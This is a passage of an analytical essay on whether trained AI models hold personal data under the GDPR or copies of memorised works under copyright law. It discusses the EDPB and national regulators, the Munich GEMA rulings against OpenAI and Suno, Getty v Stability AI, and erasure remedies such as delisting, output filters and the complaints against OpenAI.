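Because the anonymity test must be met "for any data subject", one person's data is enough to bring the whole model under the GDPR. A model that can reproduce a politician's biography is therefore not anonymous, but that is no evidence that it holds anything about Lindqvist. For erasure, she would still have to find out whether the model holds data about her.

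The EDPB does not put a number on "insignificant". It tells authorities to consider the training data (including how unusual each record is), the model and the training procedure, and the setting in which the developer releases the model. They should also consider what other information could help identify someone, how much time and money it would take to get that information, and what technology is available now or expected later. A model that anyone can download may therefore need stronger protection against attacks than one that only a company's employees can use. An older test for anonymous datasets, which authorities should apply as well, is whether anyone can single out a person, link records about them or infer information about them. The EDPB expects that models will very likely need a fuller assessment than that.

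The controller has to supply the evidence. The EDPB lists what an authority may examine, without making any item decisive:

| Kind of evidence | What the authority looks for |
|---|---|
| Sources and preparation | Steps to avoid personal data, filter them out or replace identifiers before training |
| Training method | Techniques that stop the model fitting single examples too closely, and privacy methods such as differential privacy, which limits how much one unit of data can change the result |
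| Outputs | Measures that make queries less likely to return personal data |
| Audits | Code reviews, and an analysis of why the chosen measures should work |
| Attack tests | Attempts to detect whether someone was in the training data, infer their traits, or recover the data themselves |
| Documents | Risk assessments, the data protection officer's advice, source web addresses, the ratio of training data to parameters, and reports of who tested the model, when and how |

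Passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. The EDPB also notes that measures applied to outputs may lower the risk from queries without affecting direct extraction. Suppressing outputs can therefore meet the query part of the EDPB's anonymity standard but fail the extraction part, especially if users can download the parameters and run them without the developer's filter. If the controller's documents do not convince the authority that the model is anonymous, the authority may find that the controller has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Hamburg's approach would spare the controller from having to document anonymity, because it treats every language model as free of personal data from the start.

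The two positions also differ for a company that uses someone else's model. Hamburg considers that unlawful training by the developer does not affect the lawfulness of using the model. The EDPB agrees only if the model is anonymous. If the model retains personal data, the company must appropriately check whether the developer obtained and used that data lawfully.

According to Grasshoff and colleagues, CNIL, the French authority, also requires a case-by-case assessment of the model itself. But CNIL doubts that a controller can identify a particular person within a model, except in rare cases where the parameters encode the data explicitly. A controller could then accept that the GDPR covers its model and still say that it cannot find Lindqvist in it. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that this could become a dangerous loophole. They see no easy way to close it, because an audit may measure a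 model's general tendency to leak data without settling one person's case, and it may expose other people's data.

### The model itself as personal data

In *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*, Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) go further than the EDPB. They argue that a model is itself personal data if someone can extract personal data from it by reasonably likely means. Anyone who uploads, downloads or fine-tunes the model, or shares it on a public platform, would then need a legal ground each time.

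They give four replies to the Hamburg and Danish authorities. First, the format of information is irrelevant under the GDPR, as an MP3 file of someone's voice illustrates. Second, a model differs from a statistical report because a user can enter a name and get information about that person. Third, information can be incomplete or wrong and still identify someone. The fourth is an experiment with GPT-J, which completed "The last name of the president of the USA is" with "Trump". After they used an editing method to change the answer to "Macron", the model gave the new answer to the same prompt but still produced "Trump" for a differently worded question about the president.

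The first three replies are convincing. The experiment adds less than Nolte and colleagues suggest, because Hase and colleagues found that a successful edit is poor evidence of where a model stores a fact. The original answer was already good evidence that the parameters carried the information, since the prompt did not contain it. The result of the reworded question matters more for erasure, because it showed that the fact could still be retrieved after the researchers had changed the answer to the original question.

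Saying that a model *is* personal data goes further than saying that it contains personal data. A hotel's guest book contains data about hundreds of people, and copying it processes all of their data, but a guest can ask for a single entry to be erased without having the book destroyed. Nolte and colleagues accept something like this in practice. Under the right to erasure, they discuss unlearning and editing, and they suggest that some providers might only need to filter outputs. That suggestion fits badly with their main argument, since a filter leaves in place the data that they say the parameters store. They also read the EDPB's opinion as implying that most models trained on personal data are personal data, which is a stronger position than the Board's requirement of a case-by-case assessment.

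### California's answer

California settled the question of format with Assembly Bill 1008, a statute that places AI systems capable of outputting personal information in a category of "abstract digital formats", along with metadata and compressed or encrypted files. *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (Bloomberg Tax, August 2024) reported on the Hamburg paper. The EDPB's opinion four months later made a split between the US and EU less likely, at least on whether a model can contain personal data.

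However, the bill refers to AI *systems*, which include the software around the model. If a developer adds a filter that blocks every response about Lindqvist, it can argue that the system is no longer capable of outputting her information, even though the parameters haven't changed. The bill also doesn't define how much user effort to allow for when deciding what a system is capable of outputting. Under the EDPB's test, the developer would still have to consider people who might access the parameters directly.

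### Identifiable to whom?

Whether information is personal data can also depend on who holds it. The Court of Justice addressed this in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the shareholders and creditors that Deloitte would receive their data.

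The Court held that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions. Whether the authors were identifiable was a separate question. They were identifiable to the SRB, which had the key, but might not be to Deloitte if the codes and other safeguards really prevented it from working out who had written what. The SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected the data, so the Court judged that duty from the SRB's position, whether or not Deloitte could identify the authors.

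The case did not involve an AI model. If the same reasoning applies to models, one file could contain personal data for one holder and none for another. Suppose the shop had replaced Lindqvist's name in her record with a customer number before giving the record to the developer. The record would remain personal data for the shop, but perhaps not for the developer or for anyone who later used the model. The thirty pages that name her would still be personal data for the developer. The status of the five pages that do not name her is less clear. A neighbour could identify her from the town, the trade and the year, but a stranger on another continent might not. However, the model may be able to supply the missing name, which would give anyone who has the model a means of identifying her.

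The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) had reached a similar position a year before the judgment. It argues that identification depends on the prompt, so whether a model contains personal data depends on whether someone is reasonably likely to enter a suitable prompt in a given application. The same parameters might then contain personal data in a public chatbot but not in a tool that only sorts invoices. This test is difficult for a developer that publishes its parameters to apply, because it cannot know all the applications that others will build. Not knowing gives the developer only limited protection, because under the Court's case law the data also count as personal for the transfer if a recipient can reasonably identify the person.

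### Where the attempt to change the definition stands

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It cited the *SRB* judgment in support. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for one organisation merely because another could identify the person. The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change. White reports that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, said it "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

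The member states removed the amendment from their draft in February 2026 and later returned to the narrower subject of pseudonymised data. A September draft kept the general definition but provided that pseudonymised data are not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the individual (Tar, 2026, *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise*). The Council's October position keeps the definition unchanged and adds standards for pseudonymisation. A paper from the Council of the EU describes one version of such standards, a proposed Article 29a. It would move the phrase "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's explanatory recitals into its binding text and require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying a person.

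Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament has settled its position. Tar (2026) reported in July, in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*, that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting that position, opposes any change to the definition of personal data. The current wording therefore still applies and looks likely to survive, which leaves regulators and courts to settle the dispute about parameters.

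### Statements that the model invents

If a chatbot falsely tells a user that Lindqvist went bankrupt twice, the response is still personal data. The GDPR's definition does not require information to be true, and the Article 16 right to have inaccurate data corrected would be pointless if the definition excluded false information.

Hamburg accepts this for outputs. According to its paper, someone who enters their own name into an organisation's chatbot and gets false information back may ask the organisation for access to the data, correction and, where the conditions apply, erasure, at least for the chatbot's input and output. This would not help Lindqvist much, because even if the organisation deleted the saved response, the next user might get the same false answer from the same parameters. Hamburg also considers that the GDPR's accuracy principle does not apply to the model itself.

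The EDPB, by contrast, includes inaccurate information that someone can obtain from the model, and expressly mentions data that are wrong because the model inferred them statistically. Its test covers people whose data the developer used in training, including Lindqvist. If a model generated a false claim of bankruptcy about someone who appears nowhere in its training data, that person could complain about the output, but the claim would not count in the test of whether the model contains personal data.

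It is harder to decide whether the false statement is in the model before anyone asks for it. One reasonable guide is how often the statement recurs. Nolte and colleagues found that GPT-4o spread its probabilities over several answers when asked to choose a colour, but put nearly all the probability on one answer when asked who was president of the United States in 2023. If almost all of a model's answers about Lindqvist include the false claim of two bankruptcies, its parameters hold that claim in much the same way as they hold a true one. If each answer includes a different invented misfortune, there is no particular claim to erase, and the problem is the model's general tendency to invent things about obscure people.

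Many cases will fall between these two. If the second bankruptcy appears in 1% of responses, about ten in every thousand people who ask will read it, and it is unclear whether that counts as "insignificant", the EDPB's term. If a user asks why Lindqvist went bankrupt a second time, the question already contains the false claim, and the model may repeat it without having stored it. Nolte and colleagues make a similar point about a user who asks a model to check the spelling of a CV. A fair test would therefore use neutral questions and repeat them many times. For access requests, they suggest a similar test that varies the prompts and settings and treats information that keeps coming back as more likely to be stored.

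### What Lindqvist could have erased

The positions lead to different units of erasure. The table covers cases where a GDPR ground for erasure applies and no exception does.

| Position | Unit inside the model | The real bankruptcy | The invented second bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg | None | Erasure from inputs and outputs; parameters unchanged | The same, with a right to correction |
| EDPB | Any information about her that someone can obtain by reasonable means | Covered if extraction or queries are more than insignificantly likely to reveal it | Covered on the same condition |
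| CNIL | Information about her that the controller can identify in the model | Covered in principle, but the controller may be able to show that it cannot find her | The same |
| California | Information that the AI system can output | Probably outside the right to delete, since it comes from public pages | Probably outside the right to delete, since the developer did not collect it from her |
| Nolte and colleagues | The whole model for classification; her data for erasure | Covered if someone can extract it; removal by unlearning or editing, or perhaps only a filter | The same, since accuracy is irrelevant |
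| *EDPS v SRB*, applied to models | Information from which the particular holder can identify her | Covered for anyone who can connect it with her | Covered for anyone who can connect it with her |

Nobody in this debate proposes that one person's request should normally lead to deleting an entire model. If the unit of erasure were the whole model, any one of the millions of people in a training set could remove a product that all the others use. Hamburg's answer errs in the other direction, because it lets a false or outdated statement stay in the parameters indefinitely as long as the operator deals with each output.

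The EDPB's unit lies between these and is the closest to what Lindqvist wants. It resembles the *fact* in the list of candidate units, except that a fact counts only while someone can extract it. That depends on the methods available, as the difference between 50-token and 800-token prompts on *Beloved* shows. A developer might run every known test, find nothing about Lindqvist and correctly conclude that its model holds no personal data about her. A year later, a better extraction method could make that conclusion wrong, even if nobody had changed the model's parameters.

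## Is a trained model a copy of the works it learned from?

Under the EDPB's test, a model contains personal data about Lindqvist if someone can extract the data by means reasonably likely to be used. For the song lyric, the copyright question is whether the model is itself a copy. If it is, anyone who stores or downloads the model needs permission or an exception, and the rights holder can use the remedies against unlawful copies. If it isn't, the rights holder can challenge only the copying during training and the model's outputs. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich gave opposite answers one week apart.

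### Nine lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, a German collecting society that licenses music on behalf of its authors, found that ChatGPT would reproduce lyrics from its repertoire on request, sometimes exactly and sometimes with small changes. It sued OpenAI over nine of them, ranging from the recent hit "Atemlos" to a birthday song by Rolf Zuckowski. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) describes the judgment of 11 November 2025.

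GEMA's prompts were as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos". The court compared the answers with the real lyrics and concluded from the match that the model had memorised them, even without knowing the specific training data. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. Cowen's toothpick objection is weak here because the prompts supplied a title and almost none of the text.

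EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". The court held that the model's parameters contained such a reproduction because they fixed the lyrics in a physical medium from which someone could reproduce them, and because users could perceive the lyrics indirectly through the chat interface. OpenAI objected that ChatGPT only strings together likely words and that its answers vary. The court rightly rejected this. If a model gives the correct words of a chorus a probability of 60%, that number carries information about the chorus, since a model not trained on the song would give those words a probability close to zero.

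OpenAI also relied on the EU exception for *text and data mining*, the automated analysis of digital material for patterns, correlations and other information. The exception lets people copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. The court accepted that the exception covers assembling a training collection, for example by converting web pages into machine-readable text. But it held that the exception does not cover the copies that training leaves in the model, because those copies are not preparation for any analysis.

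The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in the model and in its outputs. Each violation can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or imprisonment. OpenAI must also pay damages and disclose how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them. The court dismissed only GEMA's claim that ChatGPT had violated the real authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Data protection law might provide a remedy for this, because such an attribution is also inaccurate information about the author. The judgment was not final, and Meese thought an appeal very likely.

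A filter could stop ChatGPT from reciting the lyrics, but it would not end the reproduction that the court found in the model. To end that, OpenAI would have to change the parameters or stop using them. Keeping the model on servers outside Germany might also satisfy the part of the order about the model without erasing anything, since German copyright law applies to copies in Germany.

### Six melodies in Suno

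On 31 July 2026 the same chamber ruled against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from short text prompts. This time GEMA's claim concerned the music of six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", rather than their lyrics. As the legal publisher Conventus Law explains, Suno had trained on millions of complete recordings, which it took from YouTube by circumventing a download restriction. Before training, Suno converted the recordings into numerical tokens, which discards fine detail, so the finished model could not contain the recordings themselves.

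The court held that a model memorises a work, even without an exact copy, if its parameters take over at least part of the content and not only the patterns that a model normally extracts. The test depended on which part of the work the model had taken over, not on how much. This standard is easier to meet than in the OpenAI case, where the court had described the lyrics as taken over "completely".

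GEMA gave Suno's software the lyrics, the title and a style, and left the melody, harmony, rhythm and tempo to the model. GEMA repeated each prompt between 4 and 176 times. Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the results by entering full lyrics. The court replied that lyrics influence which syllables fall on stressed beats, but that the same words could go with entirely different music. The prompts contained no melody, so a melody matching the original song could only have come from the model. The court also found that repeating a prompt did not steer the output, because the input, the parameters and the resulting probabilities stay the same each time.

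Repetition does not change the chance of an accidental resemblance on any single attempt, but after 176 attempts the chance of at least one can be up to 176 times as high. This hardly matters for a long melody. For a short refrain, the evidence would have been stronger with a control, such as entering the lyrics of similar songs released after the training and counting how often the output happened to match their melodies. Cooper and colleagues used controls of this kind in their study of books. The court refused to appoint an expert because Suno had not engaged with the memorisation studies in evidence or offered another explanation for the resemblance, as another defendant might.

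Suno also argued that its parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. Estimates that models can store a few bits per parameter make that plausible, but GEMA had claimed only that the model held six well-known songs. The court pointed to research that links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data, an effect Suno had described for popular songs.

The court prohibited copying the songs for training in the United States, reproducing them in Germany by memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public, and producing the infringing outputs. It also ordered Suno to disclose the scale of its use and held it liable for damages. Conventus Law notes that Suno can appeal, and that whether the injunction covers versions of the software after 3.5 and 4 will arise only at enforcement. Any order that concerns a particular model has this practical problem, because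 a developer may have replaced the model before the appeals end. Someone would then have to test the new one for the same six songs.

### Objections to the Munich reasoning

*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the first Munich judgment, argues that the court stretched the meaning of reproduction by treating statistical representations as fixed copies. According to the post, the court found infringement merely because someone could reconstruct a work, although the model held no physical copy. The post also argues that the judgment undermines the text and data mining exception, since memorisation is an incidental effect of training.

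A compressed music file is also a list of numbers that software must decode before anyone can hear the song, and few people would deny that the file contains it. Storing a work as numbers therefore does not show that a model holds no copy. The argument about the exception is more serious. If developers may lawfully copy works for training but cannot reliably prevent memorisation, a right to train that ends as soon as the model retains one popular lyric is of little use to them.

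Okoń reports in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most scholars, in Germany and internationally, accept memorisation as reproduction. A minority, represented by Leistner and Antoine, disagrees because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. Suno similarly argued that a reproduction requires a stable, addressable storage state. The Munich court thought that full access to the parameters satisfied this condition. It compared the model to a progressively stored JPEG file, which scatters the information about a picture, and to an MP3 file, which discards sound that people cannot hear.

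These comparisons answer the objection about scattering. However, all the data in a JPEG file belong to one picture, so a court can order the file's destruction without affecting any other work. In a model, the parameters that produce "Daddy Cool" also help to produce other songs. Leistner and Antoine's point is therefore a weak reason to deny that the model contains a copy, but it gives much better support to the concern that a court may find a copy that nobody knows how to remove separately.

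### Stable Diffusion in the High Court

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in England for using Getty's photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts that produced them, so suppressing the outputs was enough to end that part of the dispute.

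Getty's remaining claim concerned the model itself. British law prohibits importing or distributing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article because training it in the UK would have been unlawful. It did not argue that the parameters stored its photographs. On 4 November 2025, the High Court accepted that an article could be intangible, such as a downloadable file. But it held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that a model that has never stored or reproduced any of the works is not one.

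The High Court had no claim of memorisation to decide, so it did not reject evidence of extraction, although its judgment is often contrasted with the Munich decisions. Its finding also cannot hold for Stable Diffusion in general, because researchers had extracted a portrait of Ann Graham Lotz from a version of that model. The portrait's photographer could accept the High Court's interpretation and still argue that the model stored that photograph.

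The court did find limited trade mark infringement, because early versions of the model had generated pictures with Getty or iStock watermarks. The watermarks appeared on many training images, so a model could learn to draw them without retaining any single photograph. Similarly, a model learns the lyric from many different pages.

Getty's case against Stability AI reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, Getty was to ask the court to hold Stability AI liable for infringing its copyright in the UK. If the court accepts the argument Getty made in the High Court, a model could be an infringing copy even if it stores nothing recoverable. The unit to remove would then be the whole model, because the way it was made, rather than any particular content, would make it unlawful.

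### The Advocate General on training and answers

*Like Company v Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. It does not bind the judges, who are now deliberating.

The publisher Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, complains that Google used its articles to train the models behind the chatbot Gemini, and that Gemini reproduced them in its answers. It relies on press publishers' special right over online uses of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained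 on these articles, and he does not regard training as an online use of a press publication.

In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) argues that training a language model involves reproducing protected works. He considers "the trained model in itself" separately from training and the stages before it. He also advises that the text and data mining exception generally permits the use of protected works for training. He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional.

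This is hard to reconcile with the Munich judgments. In the *Suno* case, the Munich court said that if current technology cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. Large models memorise at least some popular works, so on that view the exception would rarely protect their developers. If the Court of Justice holds that the exception extends to everything that remains in the parameters after lawful training, the Munich court's main reason for rejecting it would no longer hold. The Court of Justice could instead allow training in general but exclude memorised works from the exception.

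GEMA might win its cases even under the broader reading. The exception requires lawful access, and the Munich court held that Suno had none because it had circumvented YouTube's download restriction. In the *OpenAI* case, GEMA had declared that it reserved its works from text and data mining, and the lyrics were not freely available online with the rights holders' consent.

Szpunar's main advice concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which Gemini looks up a web page while answering a user. In his view, this can infringe a publisher's right if the chatbot circumvents a paywall or another effective technical barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. He stresses that the right does not protect facts, so a newspaper that reported on Lindqvist's bankruptcy could not use it to stop a chatbot from merely stating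 that she went bankrupt.

The example in the Hungarian case would probably fail this test. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes an article about the singer Kozsó, who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. When asked for a summary, Gemini added a pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, with a volume of 1,000 cubic metres. The article did not mention this pool, and those dimensions would give a volume of 1,875 cubic metres.

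A chatbot that recites a lyric may have retrieved it from the web rather than from its parameters, in which case changing the parameters would not stop the recitation. Anyone who relies on the Munich court's method therefore needs to rule out a web search before inferring that the model stores the lyric.

### How easy must extraction be?

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that, under US copyright law, a model is a copy of every work it has memorised. The statute defines a copy by what people can get out of it, so it does not matter whether the object stores letters, sound waves or probabilities. They reject the comparison with a video recorder, which can copy any film but contains none when it leaves the factory. A model that has memorised *Harry Potter* is much better at producing that book than at producing an unpublished novel, because training put the book into it. Their definition of memorisation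 allows any means of reconstruction, so a work can be in the model even if ordinary users never see it.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to apply a narrower, functional test, under which a model contains a copy only if it is straightforward to extract the work in outputs. They find the US statute and earlier cases largely unhelpful, because copyright law has never had to decide whether stored information is a copy when it might or might not produce the work. Cooper is an author of both papers, and the two positions are compatible. Cooper and Grimmelmann interpret the statute in light of how memorisation works, while Lemley and Cooper predict what judges will do and call the result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has previously represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, but had no clients as of July 2026.)

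US courts have not yet tested the prediction. According to Lemley and Cooper, more than a hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes US copyright, but most concern training. Courts have rejected claims that a model is a derivative work (a new work based on an existing one) merely because its developer trained it on protected material. Those rulings leave open whether a model contains a copy of a work it has memorised. The Munich court left the same question open when it applied US law to Suno's training.

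The *Suno* case shows how much the meaning of "straightforward" matters. A matching melody appeared about once in four attempts for some songs, but only once in 176 in the least frequent case. If the true rate is 1 in 176, or about 0.57%, a user needs about 122 attempts for an even chance of hearing the tune. Cooper and colleagues would count such a passage as extractable, since their main threshold was 0.1%. But a judge might reasonably decide that generating 122 songs is not a straightforward way to hear one that is available on YouTube.

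The Munich court gave the number of attempts needed to generate a song different weight for different rights. It held that Suno had not made the songs available to the public in the statutory sense, because users who may need up to 176 attempts cannot access a song at a time of their choosing. But it did not require repeatable output for a song to count as reproduced in the model.

The table applies the three approaches to the song lyric. Where a court has not decided a comparable case, the entry is an inference from its reasoning.

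| What the model does | Munich court | Cooper and Grimmelmann | Lemley and Cooper's expected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recites the lyric when asked for it by title | Copy in the model | Copy in the model | Copy in the model |
| Recites it about once in 176 identical requests | Copy in the model, as in *Suno* | Copy in the model | Unclear, depending on how much repetition a judge accepts |
| Completes it only after the user enters the first half | Unclear, since the user supplied much of the text | Copy of the part the model adds, if substantial | Unclear, but less likely than after a request by title |
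| Holds it behind a filter that no user can remove | Copy in the model, but difficult to prove from outputs | Copy in the model | Probably no copy, unless someone can use the model without the filter |
| Retells the song's story in new words | No copy on that evidence | No memorisation on that evidence | No copy on that evidence |

A rights holder can apply the functional test without access to the model's parameters. But under this test, a model's legal status can change while its parameters stay the same. If someone publishes a prompt that makes the lyric easy to extract, a model that previously contained no copy now counts as containing one. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition avoids this problem because a better prompt only reveals a copy that was already there. But a court that adopted their definition would have to decide about copies that nobody has yet managed to extract.

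### Law, facts or the kind of model?

The London and Munich rulings conflict mostly because the courts had different facts before them. In Munich, GEMA showed the judges outputs that matched the works and argued that the model contained those works. In London, Getty accepted that the model did not store its photographs but argued that it was still an infringing copy. If the High Court had seen evidence like GEMA's, the judge might well have found that the model was a copy, since she accepted that an intangible article can be one.

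The kind of model explains much less. Image generators, like language models, can memorise specific works and not only styles and shapes, as Lotz's portrait shows. Suno's software generates sound from heavily compressed recordings, but the Munich court still recognised six melodies. The book studies found even larger differences between works within one model, so whether a model contains a copy must be decided separately for each model and each work. A ruling on "Atemlos" does not settle the question for an obscure song in the same training data.

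Two disagreements are also about law, and better evidence about a model cannot settle either of them. One is whether the text and data mining exception covers works that stay in the parameters, which the Court of Justice may or may not decide in *Like Company*. The other is how much effort extraction may take before a court stops calling the result a copy.

### One lyric on 501 pages

Under the Munich approach, the rights holder in the lyric case could name the lyric as the unit of erasure without naming any page. To prove that the model holds the lyric, the rights holder would ask the model for it by title, with web search switched off, and compare the answer with the original. The rights holder would not need to identify which of the 501 pages the model learned from. That would be difficult, because the model may have learned a little from nearly all of them, including those with mistakes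 in the chorus.

The training data still matter as evidence. Copyright prohibits copying, so a developer could defend itself by showing that the lyric was never in the data in any form. OpenAI did not dispute training on GEMA's lyrics, and Suno did not dispute training on the six songs. In *Like Company*, Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the Hungarian court's questions about training, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles. A rights holder who cannot see the training data depends on an output that is hard to explain unless the model was trained on the work, and a long lyric is better evidence than a single line.

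An order that names the work also avoids disputes about the individual pages. Some of those pages are lawful, but that does not permit the developer to keep the whole lyric in a model. The developer would not have to delete the pages from the training collection if it could remove the lyric from the model another way. The order would not cover the song's title, story or year of release, and the model could still explain what the song is about.

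However, the boundaries of a work are unclear. GEMA's claim against OpenAI included slightly altered lyrics, and the *Suno* judgment covers recognisable music although no recording survives in the model. An order about the lyric would presumably also cover a version with a few wrong words, but probably not one stock phrase that appears in many other songs. Between these extremes, a court has to judge which part of the expression remains. To comply, an engineer needs that judgment in advance, as a list of passages and a permitted degree of similarity, and none of these rulings provides these.

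## What have regulators and courts ordered or accepted?

Regulators and courts have had to decide cases without the engineer's list of passages and permitted degree of similarity. The Munich orders against OpenAI and Suno name particular works inside a model, but most other measures apply to units that are easier to handle. Companies block outputs or delete files from a dataset, and American authorities have sometimes required a company to destroy a whole model.

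### Search results as a precedent

In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* printed two notices about an auction of Mario Costeja González's property to recover social security debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. The Spanish data protection authority did not order the newspaper to remove the pages, because the law had required their publication, but it ordered Google to withdraw the links. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court of Justice held that a search engine operator is a controller in its own right and may have to remove a link from the results for a person's name even if the page is lawful and stays online.

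This is called *delisting*, and its unit is a pair of one name and one link. If Lindqvist won such a claim, Google would stop showing the thirty pages to people who search for "Mara Lindqvist", but someone who searched for the town, the trade and the year could still find them. The EDPB acknowledges in its guidelines on search engines that the data remain in the search engine's index and on the original site. In 2019 the Court limited the duty to the versions of a search engine for EU member states, and in 2022 it held that an operator must delist a page if the person shows that a significant part of the information is manifestly inaccurate.

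Delisting works for two reasons that don't fully apply to AI models. First, every Google search passes through Google's own servers, so the block reaches every user it is meant for. A developer that filters a chatbot's answers has the same control only while it alone runs the model. Second, the information that remains after delisting is in someone else's publication, which freedom of expression may protect. The developer lacks this justification because the information remains in its own model's parameters.

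### Name filters

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off any answer that contained the name "David Mayer". Several other names had the same effect, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false statement that he had gone to prison for bribery, and Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian data protection authority. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and lifted the block on it.

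A filter like this matches the text of a name, so it stopped the chatbot from discussing anyone called David Mayer. Reporters also found that the names worked normally in OpenAI's interface for software developers, which suggests that the block was in one product rather than in the model. If OpenAI blocked Lindqvist's name, a user could still learn about her bankruptcy by asking about the trader who failed in her town that year, as long as the answer did not name her.

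CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) accepts output filters as a fallback when retraining is disproportionate, provided the controller shows that they work and that users can't get around them. It prefers general rules that detect personal data in an answer and replace them. It ranks a blacklist of people who have complained second, partly because the list can leak. If a chatbot talks about everyone in a town except one person, an attacker may guess that this person was in the training data and asked to be removed.

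Filters fail once the developer publishes the parameters. The most robust filters, as CNIL notes, are part of the system around the model, so anyone who downloads the model gets it without them. The developer can supply a filter and ask others to install it, but in practice cannot make them do so. If the song lyric is in the parameters, someone running the model without the filter can ask for it.

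### The complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen

In response to a user, ChatGPT generated a false claim that Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. The answer also included true details about his life. In March 2025 noyb (2025), a digital rights organisation in Vienna, complained on his behalf to the Norwegian data protection authority, arguing that OpenAI had violated the GDPR's accuracy principle.

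According to its case page, noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to stop it producing inaccurate results. These requests apply to different units, since deleting the output removes only a saved conversation, while fine-tuning changes the model's parameters. Fine-tuning is closer to what Holmen needs. Deleting training data would probably not help, because the accusation was invented and there is no reason to think any document contained it.

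ChatGPT has since stopped generating the story. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that noyb attributes this to the chatbot's new access to web search. A search result can keep a false statement out of an answer without removing it from the parameters, so the same model might generate the story again with search switched off. In an earlier noyb complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI explained that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts.

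The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) took over Holmen's complaint because OpenAI's European subsidiary is in Ireland. Jansen reported in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the DPC was still handling it in October 2026. According to Jansen, whether an invented statement counts as personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The invented statements about Holmen should easily count, because the true details that accompanied them made them believable.

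### Italy's case against OpenAI

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, went further than any other in Europe. In March 2023 it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. It lifted the ban in April on nine conditions, which *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out. One condition required an online tool through which anyone, including people who had never used ChatGPT, could have inaccurate data about them corrected. If correction was technically impossible, OpenAI had to erase the data.

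That order of steps suits a database, where deleting an entry is easier than finding out what it should say, but a developer that can't change what a model's parameters hold about a person probably can't cleanly delete it either. OpenAI told the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali that it corrects errors by fine-tuning where possible and otherwise keeps the person's information out of the answers. For erasure, it said it stops ChatGPT from returning the data in conversations and filters them out of the training data for future models. Neither of these erasure measures changes the current model's parameters. OpenAI also argued that data lose their material form once software turns them into tokens, which resembles the Hamburg authority's argument and has the same flaw.

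In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. The fine covered an unreported data breach, the lack of a documented legal ground for training, poor information, missing age checks and a failure to carry out an earlier information campaign as ordered. It did not cover inaccurate answers, which the authority had raised during the investigation. The authority had sent its files on continuing infringements to Ireland.

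On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court, the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), annulled the Garante's whole decision. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case over to the Irish authority, which became the lead authority for OpenAI on 15 February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still open. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary published the day after the judgment, describes the annulled decision as the only final one in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, and notes that the Garante could still appeal.

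The commentary gives more credit to the 2023 ban than to the fine. Within weeks of the ban, OpenAI published a privacy notice and introduced a way to opt out of training. These were real changes, but they apply to future data. Neither the Italian proceedings nor Holmen's complaint has produced a ruling on whether blocking an answer counts as erasing the data behind it.

### Deleting the source data

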